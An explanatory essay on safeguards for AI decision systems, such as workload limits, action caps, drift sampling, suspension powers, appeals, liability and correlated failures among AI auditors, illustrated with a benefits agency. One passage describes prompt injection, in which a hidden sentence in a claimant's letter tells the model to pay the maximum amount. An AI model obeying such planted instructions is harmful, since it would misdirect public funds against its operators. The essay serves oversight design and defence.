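Some industries limit how much a person may check. US federal rules allow a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and require the laboratory to set a lower limit for any worker whose results justify one. EU aviation rules say that staff who view a continuous stream of X-ray images should normally stop after 20 minutes and do something else for at least 10. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar rotation for people who oversee AI agents, along with training in recognising fatigue, but no trial has tested their proposal.

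A daily limit on how many files each person reviews targets rushed and tired review, and it is easy to enforce. It also shows how much staff time careful oversight takes. If the benefits agency let each caseworker review no more than 30 files a day, it could no longer keep up by having people skim. It would have to hire more caseworkers, leave most claims unread, or process fewer claims.

It is uncertain how much a limit improves the correction rate, because extra time does little to help a caseworker who has no evidence to check or has already decided to trust the model.

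### What the screen asks people to do

A screen with a case, an answer and an "accept" button encourages people either to accept without checking or to redo the whole job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, saw the second response in workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored.

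The groups then designed better screens on paper. Two of the four left out the decision to accept or reject each answer and kept only a button for finishing the task. One separated finding errors from fixing them. All four wanted to sort or group the answers to focus on the important ones, such as those of students who had narrowly failed, and several wanted to see how confident the AI was. Participants also asked for contact with other overseers, and one group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers.

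These designs address overseers' confusion about the job and their boredom, which may lead them to stop looking. But nobody built the screens or measured whether people catch more errors with them. Without an "accept" button, an answer that nobody opens counts as approved, and sorting by the AI's confidence hides its confident errors. Some participants wanted to discuss the marks with a chatbot that had a human name, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias.

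The participants' complaint also applies to cognitive forcing. Making people judge every case before they see the AI's answer amounts to having them grade everything again, which the participants disliked and had no time for. An agency could reserve that step for a few consequential cases, such as proposed refusals that would leave a family without income, and give the caseworker the full 12 minutes for each.

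## Safeguards that do not rely on the case-by-case reviewer

Even a caseworker with 12 minutes for each file and a well-designed screen will miss some of the model's errors. The benefits agency can also decide not to use the model, limit what it may do, check its results after release, switch it off, let claimants appeal, or make someone pay for the harm. None of these safeguards requires the caseworker to notice an error in the file.

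### Deciding whether to use the system

Green wants governments to replace their reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, its leaders would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight they plan to add. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan.

The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable. Some scholars and campaigners, for example, want to ban facial recognition and predictive policing however accurate they become. If no ban applies, the agency considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. It bases that trust on rigorous tests and access to the code and training data. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that follow fixed rules, and Green warns that too much human involvement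 could make those decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the other cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

Green proposes experiments on how people use the algorithm, first with laypeople online and then with the staff who would use it. In 2022 he found no policy that required such tests before deployment. For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the city council's consent to use a surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as US agencies already do with new regulations.

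One objection is that many agencies couldn't do this. The benefits agency would need nearly 7,000 correct files just to measure its caseworkers' false overrides precisely enough. According to The Regulatory Review, Price similarly notes that many small or underfunded hospitals lack the expertise, equipment and staff to test AI systems locally.

Green's proposal eases the burden of testing somewhat. It applies only above a certain level of risk, developers can run some of the experiments, and tests with laypeople are quick. But the agency must still prove its case, and if it can't produce the evidence, it can't use the algorithm. That seems right if its staff already do the job tolerably well, but it is harder to accept at a rural clinic that has no specialist to use instead of the software. Small agencies could share the cost of a test, though Green cites evidence that people's responses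 to an algorithm depend on local details.

Public approval can also fail. A council may vote for a bad system because the people it harms are few or unpopular, and the vote then makes the system harder to criticise. The provider may also change the model a month after the vote. Green therefore wants the agency's plan to include continued monitoring of how staff use the algorithm.

### Limiting what the system may do

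Engineers and managers can set limits before the system handles its first case. They need to know which actions would do the most harm, but they don't have to predict which outputs will be wrong.

For example, the benefits agency could let the model approve claims by itself but never refuse one. Suppose 3,000 of the model's 10,000 monthly proposals are refusals, and its 300 errors are split evenly between refusals and approvals. The five caseworkers have just enough time to read 3,000 files properly, so they read every proposed refusal. As in the routing example, they correct 70 percent of the errors they read and wrongly override 1 percent of the correct proposals.

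| | People wrongly refused | People wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers skim all 10,000 proposals | 159 | 119 |
| Model may approve alone, caseworkers read every refusal | 45 | 179 |

The limit protects people who need the money but leads to more wrong payments, which the agency can sometimes recover. It also encourages fraud, because anyone who learns how to make the model approve a claim can avoid review by a caseworker.

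AI agents need limits on their actions as well as on their uses. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the model only propose actions, while separate software allows or blocks them. One reason is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a language model reads. For example, a claimant's letter might contain a sentence telling the model to pay the maximum amount. A model that controls its own permissions may follow that instruction, but a separate program with a $500 limit will still block any payment above it.

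Kasneci and Kasneci would let agents carry out low-risk actions automatically, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification of high-risk ones. The medium-risk actions still depend on a reviewer who is subject to approval fatigue, so an organisation has to keep that group small. The separate program also can't check whether a permitted action is correct. It would allow a $400 payment to the wrong claimant, and a thousand more like it unless it also caps the total.

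*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends that systems stop or hand over to a person when conditions fall outside what they can handle. A welfare system might do so when a claimant's declared income conflicts with official records. But the EDPS warns that automated systems often can't detect their own limits. A fixed rule about conflicting records is therefore safer than relying on the model's own uncertainty estimate, although the rule catches only the conflicts specified in advance.

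Reversible actions and delays give people time to discover a mistake. The agency could suspend a payment before it closes a claim, or wait 30 days before it takes money from someone's wages. A delay achieves little if nobody uses it to check the decision, as with the questionnaires that MIDAS sent before it took people's money. Delays can also do harm, because a family with no income may not be able to wait 30 days for an approved payment.

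### Checking for drift

After release, the agency can look for changes that no caseworker would see in a single file. Suppose tests before release put the model's error rate at 3 percent. Each month the agency draws 400 claims at random, and two experienced officials decide them without seeing the model's proposals. If nothing has changed, they should find about 12 errors, but chance will move the number up and down. The usual size of that variation is the standard deviation:

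√(400 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 3.4

The agency sets its alarm at about two standard deviations above 12, which means 19 errors or more.

| Model's true error rate | Errors expected in 400 files | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (no change) | 12 | about 3.5% |
| 4% | 16 | about 25% |
| 9% (after the change in the income rules) | 36 | over 99% |

The check would almost certainly catch the bad month in which the rules changed, and would raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years. But it is poor at detecting small declines. A rise in the error rate from 3 to 4 percent means 100 more wrong proposals a month, and the check would miss it three times out of four. Pooling three months of samples raises the chance of detection to about half, but by then the model has made 300 extra errors. The agency should also keep comparing results with the original 3 percent, because if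 it compares each month only with the one before, the model can get steadily worse without setting off the alarm.

At 12 minutes per file for each official, the check takes 160 hours a month, more than a quarter of the time the caseworkers have for review. It lets the officials compare the same 400 files with the final decisions to see whether the caseworkers have got worse too. They will miss the problem if they still apply the old income rules themselves.

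The benefits agency can find the right answer by rereading the file, but a screening programme often has to wait for it. Suppose a programme screens 5,000 women a month, and an update in January makes its mammography software miss more cancers. If the programme follows each month's women for a year before counting missed cancers, it won't have the count for January until the following January, after the faulty version has read the mammograms of 60,000 women.

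Counting missed cancers too early can mislead. Suppose 10 normally come to light within a year of each month's screening, a quarter of them in the first six months. If the update raises the yearly number to 16, only four will have appeared after six months, and a manager who compares four with the usual 10 will think the software has improved. The manager should compare four with the two or three that normally appear in six months, but a difference that small is weak evidence. For an earlier warning, the programme can watch for sudden changes in the share of images the software flags. That share may also change because different women came for screening, so a sudden change is a reason to investigate but does not measure error.

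The spot checks that Price proposes could assess how the software works at a small clinic whose own staff can't do so, provided the experts draw enough cases from it. A clinic that contributes 1 percent of a national sample of 400 supplies four cases, from which the experts would learn almost nothing about how the software works there.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Chapter IX of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. A provider usually can't see whether a hospital's diagnosis was right, so it depends on hospitals to find out and report it.

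Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, to the national authority. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

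According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts on the same dates as the Act's other high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists early detection of risks among the aims. Reporting can warn other users after the first visible accident, but the deadlines start only once somebody notices the incident. The benefits agency's 720 uncorrected errors in its bad month would look like unrelated disappointments, and possibly none would prompt a report, whereas a random sample would reveal the errors within the month.

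### The power to suspend or roll back

A warning helps only if someone has the power to act on it. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

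The benefits agency should name one manager who can suspend the model without asking permission, and a deputy for when she is away. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a suspension, because a manager who first sees a bad number when claims are piling up has a strong incentive to call it a fluke.

For instance, 19 errors in the monthly sample could trigger a second sample within a week, while 25 would mean immediate suspension. With the model at its usual 3 percent, the sample would reach 25 errors by chance less than once in a thousand months. At 9 percent, it would do so about 98 percent of the time. In the bad month, about 36 uncorrected errors reach claimants every working day, so acting a week earlier spares about 180 people a wrong decision. Suspension doesn't help people who have already received a wrong decision, so the agency also has to review the earlier cases and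 correct the errors.

The right replacement for the model depends on why it failed. If an update broke it, the agency can roll back to the previous version, provided its contract gives it access to that version. Rolling back doesn't help when the income rules have changed, because the older version applies the old rules too. Without any model, the five caseworkers can decide only 3,000 claims a month properly, leaving another 7,000 people waiting. A manager who knows this will hesitate to suspend the model. She is more likely to act if she can suspend it only for claims that the new rules affect, and if the agency has kept enough trained staff to decide those by hand.

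Under the EU AI Act, the national authority must take appropriate measures, which can include taking the product off the market, within seven days of receiving an incident report. The provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. In practice, an organisation that rolls back to an earlier version should keep a copy of the faulty version and its records.

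### Notice and appeal

The person affected by a decision often has information that the model and the reviewer lack, for example that the income on file belongs to someone else. To use it, she needs to know that a decision was made about her, what it was based on, and how to challenge it.

In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, people seldom appeal when an insurer refuses to cover a treatment. Certain treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, counts 4.1 million requests for approval that insurers fully or partly denied that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7 percent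 of the denials appealed. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to argue it, so we can't conclude from the appeals that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. If 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and 93 of the people wrongly denied appeal along with 22 of those correctly denied, 81 percent of the 115 appeals should succeed. If 500 of the denials are wrong but the same 115 people appeal, the appeal figures will be identical, although the error rate is almost four times as high.

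About 9 percent of all denials in 2024 were successfully appealed. This isn't a firm minimum for the error rate because, as KFF points out, some denials may have been reversed only because the appeal supplied a document missing from the original request.

To estimate how often denials are wrong, somebody has to examine a random sample of them, including those nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a study by the US health department's inspector general, examined a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Of all denials in 2019, patients appealed only 7.5 percent and insurers reversed a little over 6 percent. If the sampled week was typical, appeals failed to correct at least half of the wrong denials.

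For some kinds of care, appeals succeed so often that the success rate is itself a warning sign. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* looked at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and insurers reversed 95 percent of those. The inspector general was concerned about the denials nobody had appealed, but didn't claim that 95 percent of all the denials were wrong.

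Newer figures also show that an appeal's success depends partly on who will check the insurer's answer. In KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in 2025. Large insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, reversed 47 percent. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid's private plans have no such step, and the inspector general has suggested that this may explain part of the difference. The 67 percent isn't directly comparable with the previous year's 80.7 percent, which covers more insurers and also includes urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received.

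Appeals can't correct every kind of error. People don't appeal payments they shouldn't have received, and a woman whose cancer the software missed doesn't know there is anything to challenge. Appeals also put the work of correcting errors on people who may be ill or poor, and a reversal can come too late to help. When an appeal succeeds, the agency can check other files for the same fault, which helps claimants who didn't appeal.

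### Liability

A court can order the people responsible for a harmful system to pay for the damage. The order comes after the harm, sometimes years later, but the prospect of paying can make a company take precautions beforehand.

In the US, courts often judge negligence by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

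B < P × L

Suppose the benefits agency's monthly drift check costs $8,000 in staff time. Without it, there is a 2 percent chance each month of a fault that costs claimants $1 million, which the check would prevent. The expected loss is $20,000 a month, so by this formula the agency should pay for the check. In real cases, nobody knows the probability of a fault very well.

If the law looks only at the last person who could have intervened, it makes the overseer a moral crumple zone. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin's 2026 commentary for a Harvard law journal's online digest, describes how this happens to social workers who use predictive tools. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow the tool and it discriminates. Green thinks overseers should still be responsible, but only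 when anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job. Agency leaders who had no evidence that staff could catch the errors shouldn't be able to blame staff for missing them.

Htin, a lawyer, proposes dividing the duties between deployer and developer. The deployer would have to design the work around what people can actually do, and train them for the system's failures as well as its normal operation. The developer would have to show that the system is robust and that people can oversee it. If the system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Both would have to monitor the system after release and report failures. Htin argues that a developer can often prevent a problem once for less than it would cost every user to guard against it.

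Dividing responsibility this way matches what each party controls. The benefits agency sets its caseworkers' workload, and the provider trains the model. But Htin relies heavily on recognised frameworks and documents, and a company can follow a framework without showing that its overseers catch errors. Htin would also treat it as a breach of duty to deploy an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without aids such as highlighted inputs. In the trial with hospital clinicians and biased models, highlighting parts of the X-ray made no significant difference. A court that required highlighting might make companies spend money on the wrong precaution. Evidence from testing whether overseers catch errors would be a better defence.

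The main alternative is strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The injured person doesn't have to prove what the developer should have done differently, which can be nearly impossible with a complex model. Htin objects that strict liability would discourage innovation, particularly open-source development, and fits poorly with products that keep changing after sale. But under Htin's rule, the victim would usually bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented.

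Both rules work only if someone brings a claim. Few people will sue over a $350 blood test, and people who never learn that software influenced a decision may not know whom to sue. Insurers can help without waiting for a lawsuit, by charging a hospital more if it doesn't monitor its software. But they too base their prices on the failures they hear about.

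## Combining safeguards and the arithmetic of shared failures

Insurers and courts deal with harm that has already happened, a spending cap prevents only the harm somebody thought to cap, and the other safeguards have gaps too. The table lists the main failures of human oversight, the safeguards that address each one, and those that might seem to but don't.

| Failure | Safeguards that address it | Safeguards that don't |
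|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has too little time for each case | Workload limits, giving people fewer cases | Explanations, a right to override |
| The reviewer follows a wrong output | A second reader who hasn't seen the model's answer | Warnings about automation bias |
| The reviewer overrules correct outputs | Requiring two people to agree, dropping routine review | A more accurate model |
| The model is wrong and confident | Random checks of confident outputs | Routing by confidence |
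| The model gets worse after release | Monthly random samples, power to suspend | Tests before release |
| The case is hard for both model and reviewer | Evidence of another kind, such as a different medical test | A second reader with the same training and images |
| The file itself is wrong | Notice and appeal, comparison with outside records | A second reader of the same file |
| An AI agent does something irreversible | Blocked actions, spending caps, delays | Appeals, liability, later audits |

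Random samples come closest to covering the list. Officials who recheck 400 files a month can discover that caseworkers defer to the model or overrule it too often, that the model makes confident errors, or that it has got worse. But they correct only the errors in the files they draw, and they learn about an agent's irreversible action too late. They will also probably misjudge a file that contains somebody else's income, and claimants are likely to appeal that error only when it costs them money.

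Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made a similar comparison of seven methods of designing and training AI systems so that they don't cause harm. They checked each method against seven conditions in which it might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the methods share the same weaknesses. The exercise was theoretical, and they use a simple example to show why shared weaknesses matter. If ten protections each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, they all fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

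### Three layers at the benefits agency

Real safeguards fall between those extremes. Suppose the benefits agency adds a second check after its caseworkers, and claimants can appeal. When the agency tests that check on its own, it catches half of the model's errors. The table tracks the month's 300 wrong outputs through each layer and ignores false overrides.

| Wrong outputs remaining | Second check independent of the caseworkers | Second check shares their blind spots |
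|---|---|---|
| From the model | 300 | 300 |
| After caseworkers correct 40% | 180 | 180 |
| After the second check | 90 | 144 |
| After appeals correct a tenth of the rest | 81 | about 130 |

In the right-hand column, the second check catches only 20 percent of the errors that reach it. Tested alone on all 300 errors, it could still catch 150, but the caseworkers would correct 114 of those anyway. The agency would see the same test score in both cases, so it can't choose between two checks by their scores alone. It has to test them on errors that its caseworkers missed.

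The difference between the columns comes from the correlation between the two checks' misses, written ρ. Correlation is covariance rescaled so that 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always miss the same errors. If the caseworkers miss a share a of the errors and the second check misses a share b, then:

share that both miss = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The caseworkers miss 0.6 of the errors and the second check misses 0.5. If ρ is 0, 0.3 of the errors, or 90, get past both. The 144 errors in the right-hand column are 0.48 of the total, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.73.

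### The beta factor

Engineers who build backup systems have long had to estimate what fraction of a backup's failures share a cause with failures of the equipment it protects. They call this fraction the beta factor. For example, if a backup pump fails ten times, nine of them because of power cuts that also stopped the main pump, the backup's beta factor is 0.9.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems that audit other AI systems. Suppose an AI auditor misses 10 percent of faults and has a beta factor of 0.9. Then 9 percent of all faults get past it for reasons it shares with every auditor built on the same model, and adding more of those auditors can help only with the other 1 percent. If two auditors each missed 10 percent of faults but failed independently, together they would miss only 1 percent of all faults.

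Their main example is an AI agent that matches a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. The company's internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the AI provider's logs. This audit finds and reports 5.9 percent of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only the kinds of fault that the logs can reveal. It would never detect an employee who rewrote the logs, however many agents read them. To catch that, the company needs records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

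Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 5.9 percent by assuming a beta factor of 0.9 and assuming that the team reports 60 percent of what its agent finds. Other values they consider plausible give results from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. They say that the beta factor of AI auditors has not been measured.

The claim that extra auditors soon stop helping is also uncertain. It assumes that some faults defeat every auditor built on the same model. If faults instead range from easy to hard, each extra auditor keeps finding a few more. In one of the paper's examples, a pair of auditors would miss the same share of faults under both assumptions, but nine auditors would miss 4.6 percent if some faults defeat them all and 0.9 percent if faults range from easy to hard. A company would therefore need to test at least three auditors together to tell how well a large panel would perform.

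### How many checks a panel is worth

Another way to measure overlap is to ask how many independent checks would be as informative as the ones an organisation has. Suppose n checks each have the same variance, v, in their errors, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

(v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of independent checks has variance v divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of checks:

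effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, two checks are equivalent to 1.33 independent checks, nine to 1.8, and a hundred to 1.98. The number stays below 2 however many checks the organisation adds, and in general the limit is 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. The answer given by most of 100 people was treated as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

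All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time, which is probably much more often than a manager who saw them agree would expect.

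Better models may not solve the problem of shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an earlier paper by Ghanem, reports research in which models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. It also describes a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment on independently written software, this time with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs again shared many failures.

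### Checks of a different kind

People can add something that another model doesn't. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether people and four AI models could spot fake photographs of the kind someone might submit in a dispute over damaged goods, using 200 real photographs and 1,200 AI-generated ones. All four models missed the same 38.8 percent of the fakes, compared with the 9.9 percent expected if their errors were independent.

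Much of that overlap arose because some image generators produced far more convincing fakes than others. Even if the models' errors had been independent for each generator's images, the published detection rates imply that about 29 percent of the fakes would still have gotten past all four. So similarities between the models don't fully explain the shared failures, and replacing one model with an equally good one from another company might achieve little.

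The models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 with each other, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 with those of 136 ordinary people. The people were only 64.8 percent accurate, but they noticed different things. For example, all four models confidently classified a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes as real, while one person rejected it on the grounds that nobody would serve that.

People and models both failed on 15.2 percent of the images. These images need a third kind of check that doesn't depend on looking at the picture. A shop could ask for the damaged item back, and the benefits agency could get a claimant's earnings from the employer instead of relying on a photograph of a payslip.

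Automatic tests based on written rules can also catch errors that several models miss. Zietsman (2026) planted errors in short computer programs and asked four AI systems to review them. One program broke a medical coding rule about which codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis. None of the systems noticed the error in any of 20 attempts, while an automatic test based on the rule caught it immediately. The test had an advantage, because the person who wrote it knew where the error was. But if an organisation already knows a rule, it makes sense to enforce it with ordinary software.

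### Reviewing food-assistance payments

A simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, compares a single method of review with a combination of methods. State agencies decide how much each household receives. From October 2027, a 2025 law will require states to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6 percent of benefits. Errors include overpayments and underpayments.

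*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used government audit data to simulate checks made after a caseworker's decision but before payment. In one method, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search the riskiest. In another, AI reads every file and flags possible errors, and reviewers check only the flags. In the combined method, reviewers check the flags and then search unflagged cases in order of risk. The table shows how many jurisdictions each method brought below a 6 percent error rate, out of the 27 (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above it.

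| Method | Main assumptions | AI flags every error it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review, riskiest cases first | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags only | 19 | 21 |
| AI flags, then ordinary review | 26 | 27 |

So even an AI that never missed a detectable error would leave six jurisdictions above the limit if reviewers checked only the cases it flagged. This is partly because the AI can't detect errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. When Chohlas-Wood's simulation instead gave the AI enough outside information to make most of these errors detectable, checking only the flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6 percent, even though the AI still missed a fifth of the detectable errors.

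Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80 percent of detectable errors, that 80 percent of its flags are real errors, and that reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80 percent of the real errors flagged. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, is assumed to take ten minutes and to have a 50 percent chance of correcting every error in that part. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that all these successes and failures are independent and, apparently, that reviewers never make a correct payment wrong. No state ran this system, and no AI read any files.

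The simulation favours the combination by assuming that an ordinary reviewer has the same 50 percent chance of finding income from an undisclosed job as of finding a typing error. If she reads the same file as the AI, she can't see that income either. She would need to call an employer or search another database, which could take much longer than ten minutes. The simulation is good evidence that a perfect reader of incomplete files isn't enough, but weaker evidence that ordinary review would find what that reader misses.

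### What extra layers cost

Each layer takes staff time. If the benefits agency's second check is another person spending 3.6 minutes on each of the 10,000 claims, it takes 600 hours a month. An independent check removes 90 errors, which works out to a little under seven hours of staff time per error removed, but if the second person shares the caseworkers' blind spots, the check removes 36 errors, at nearly 17 hours each.

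The second check can also add errors. Counting their false overrides, the caseworkers leave 277 wrong decisions. Suppose the second checker overrules 1 percent of correct decisions and catches the errors the caseworkers added at the same rate as the model's errors. The independent check then reduces the total to 236, but the overlapping one raises it to 319, which is worse than no review. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model has no term for false findings, and they acknowledge that more auditing will always look better in such a model.

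In other cases, an extra layer of review pays for itself. In the SNAP simulation, reviewing enough cases to get the error rate below 6 percent generally cost a state far less than the smallest penalty it would otherwise owe. But the federal error rate counts only errors in benefits paid out, so a state could meet the target while wrongly refusing people benefits.

Safeguards can also cause delays. Chohlas-Wood warns that checks before payment could slow approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents, effects the simulation doesn't measure. If the benefits agency's overlapping check added two days to every claim, 10,000 people would wait longer so that 36 could get a better decision. Checking a random sample after release delays nobody, and a spending limit in software delays only the payments it blocks.

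People may also work less carefully when they know somebody else will check their work. The economic model in *Redundancy and Reliability* shows how adding people to a team can make it less reliable, because each person puts in less effort. At the benefits agency, caseworkers who expect a second check might correct 25 percent of errors instead of 40, letting 225 through. If the second check catches 20 percent of those, 180 remain, the same number as without it. If it catches half, about 113 remain, which is still an improvement.

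Procedures can create the same problem even when reviewers stay diligent. In the main version of the SNAP simulation, reviewers don't search a case further once the AI has flagged something in it, so if the AI flags a typing error, they can miss a larger error elsewhere in the file. When reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, the combination brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, though usually at a higher cost.

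In an essay on nuclear security quoted by fs.blog, Scott Sagan warns that independence in design "is not necessarily independence in fact". An agency can plant errors to see whether its caseworkers correct fewer of them after it adds another safeguard.

### An order for choosing

An organisation that can't afford every safeguard can narrow the choice by considering, in order, severity, reversibility, speed, whether errors can be seen, and who is available to act.

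Severity comes first because it determines how much protection is justified. If the worst likely error is a small overpayment, checking a sample of decisions each month may be enough. If the error could kill someone or leave a family homeless, the organisation needs at least two safeguards that fail for different reasons, and should consider doing without the system if it can't find them.

Those safeguards must work before the system acts if the harm can't be undone. The benefits agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. It should therefore put its strongest checks before refusals, and can rely more on later sampling to catch wrong approvals. If an AI agent could delete a company's only copy of its records, software has to block the deletion, because appeals and audits would come too late.

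Speed rules out some kinds of human review. A person can read a benefit claim before the decision goes out, but can't approve each action of an agent that makes a hundred payments a minute. She can instead limit the agent's total spending and investigate when it stops.

Next, the organisation has to ask who could spot an error, and from what evidence. A caseworker with enough time can catch an error that shows in the file. If the file is wrong, the agency needs information from the claimant or an outside record. A hospital may find a missed cancer only by following up its patients.

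The last step is to assign each safeguard to people who have the time and authority to carry it out. At the benefits agency, reading every proposed refusal properly would use up the caseworkers' review time, leaving none for the monthly sample. If the agency can't provide the people, it should give the model fewer claims to decide.
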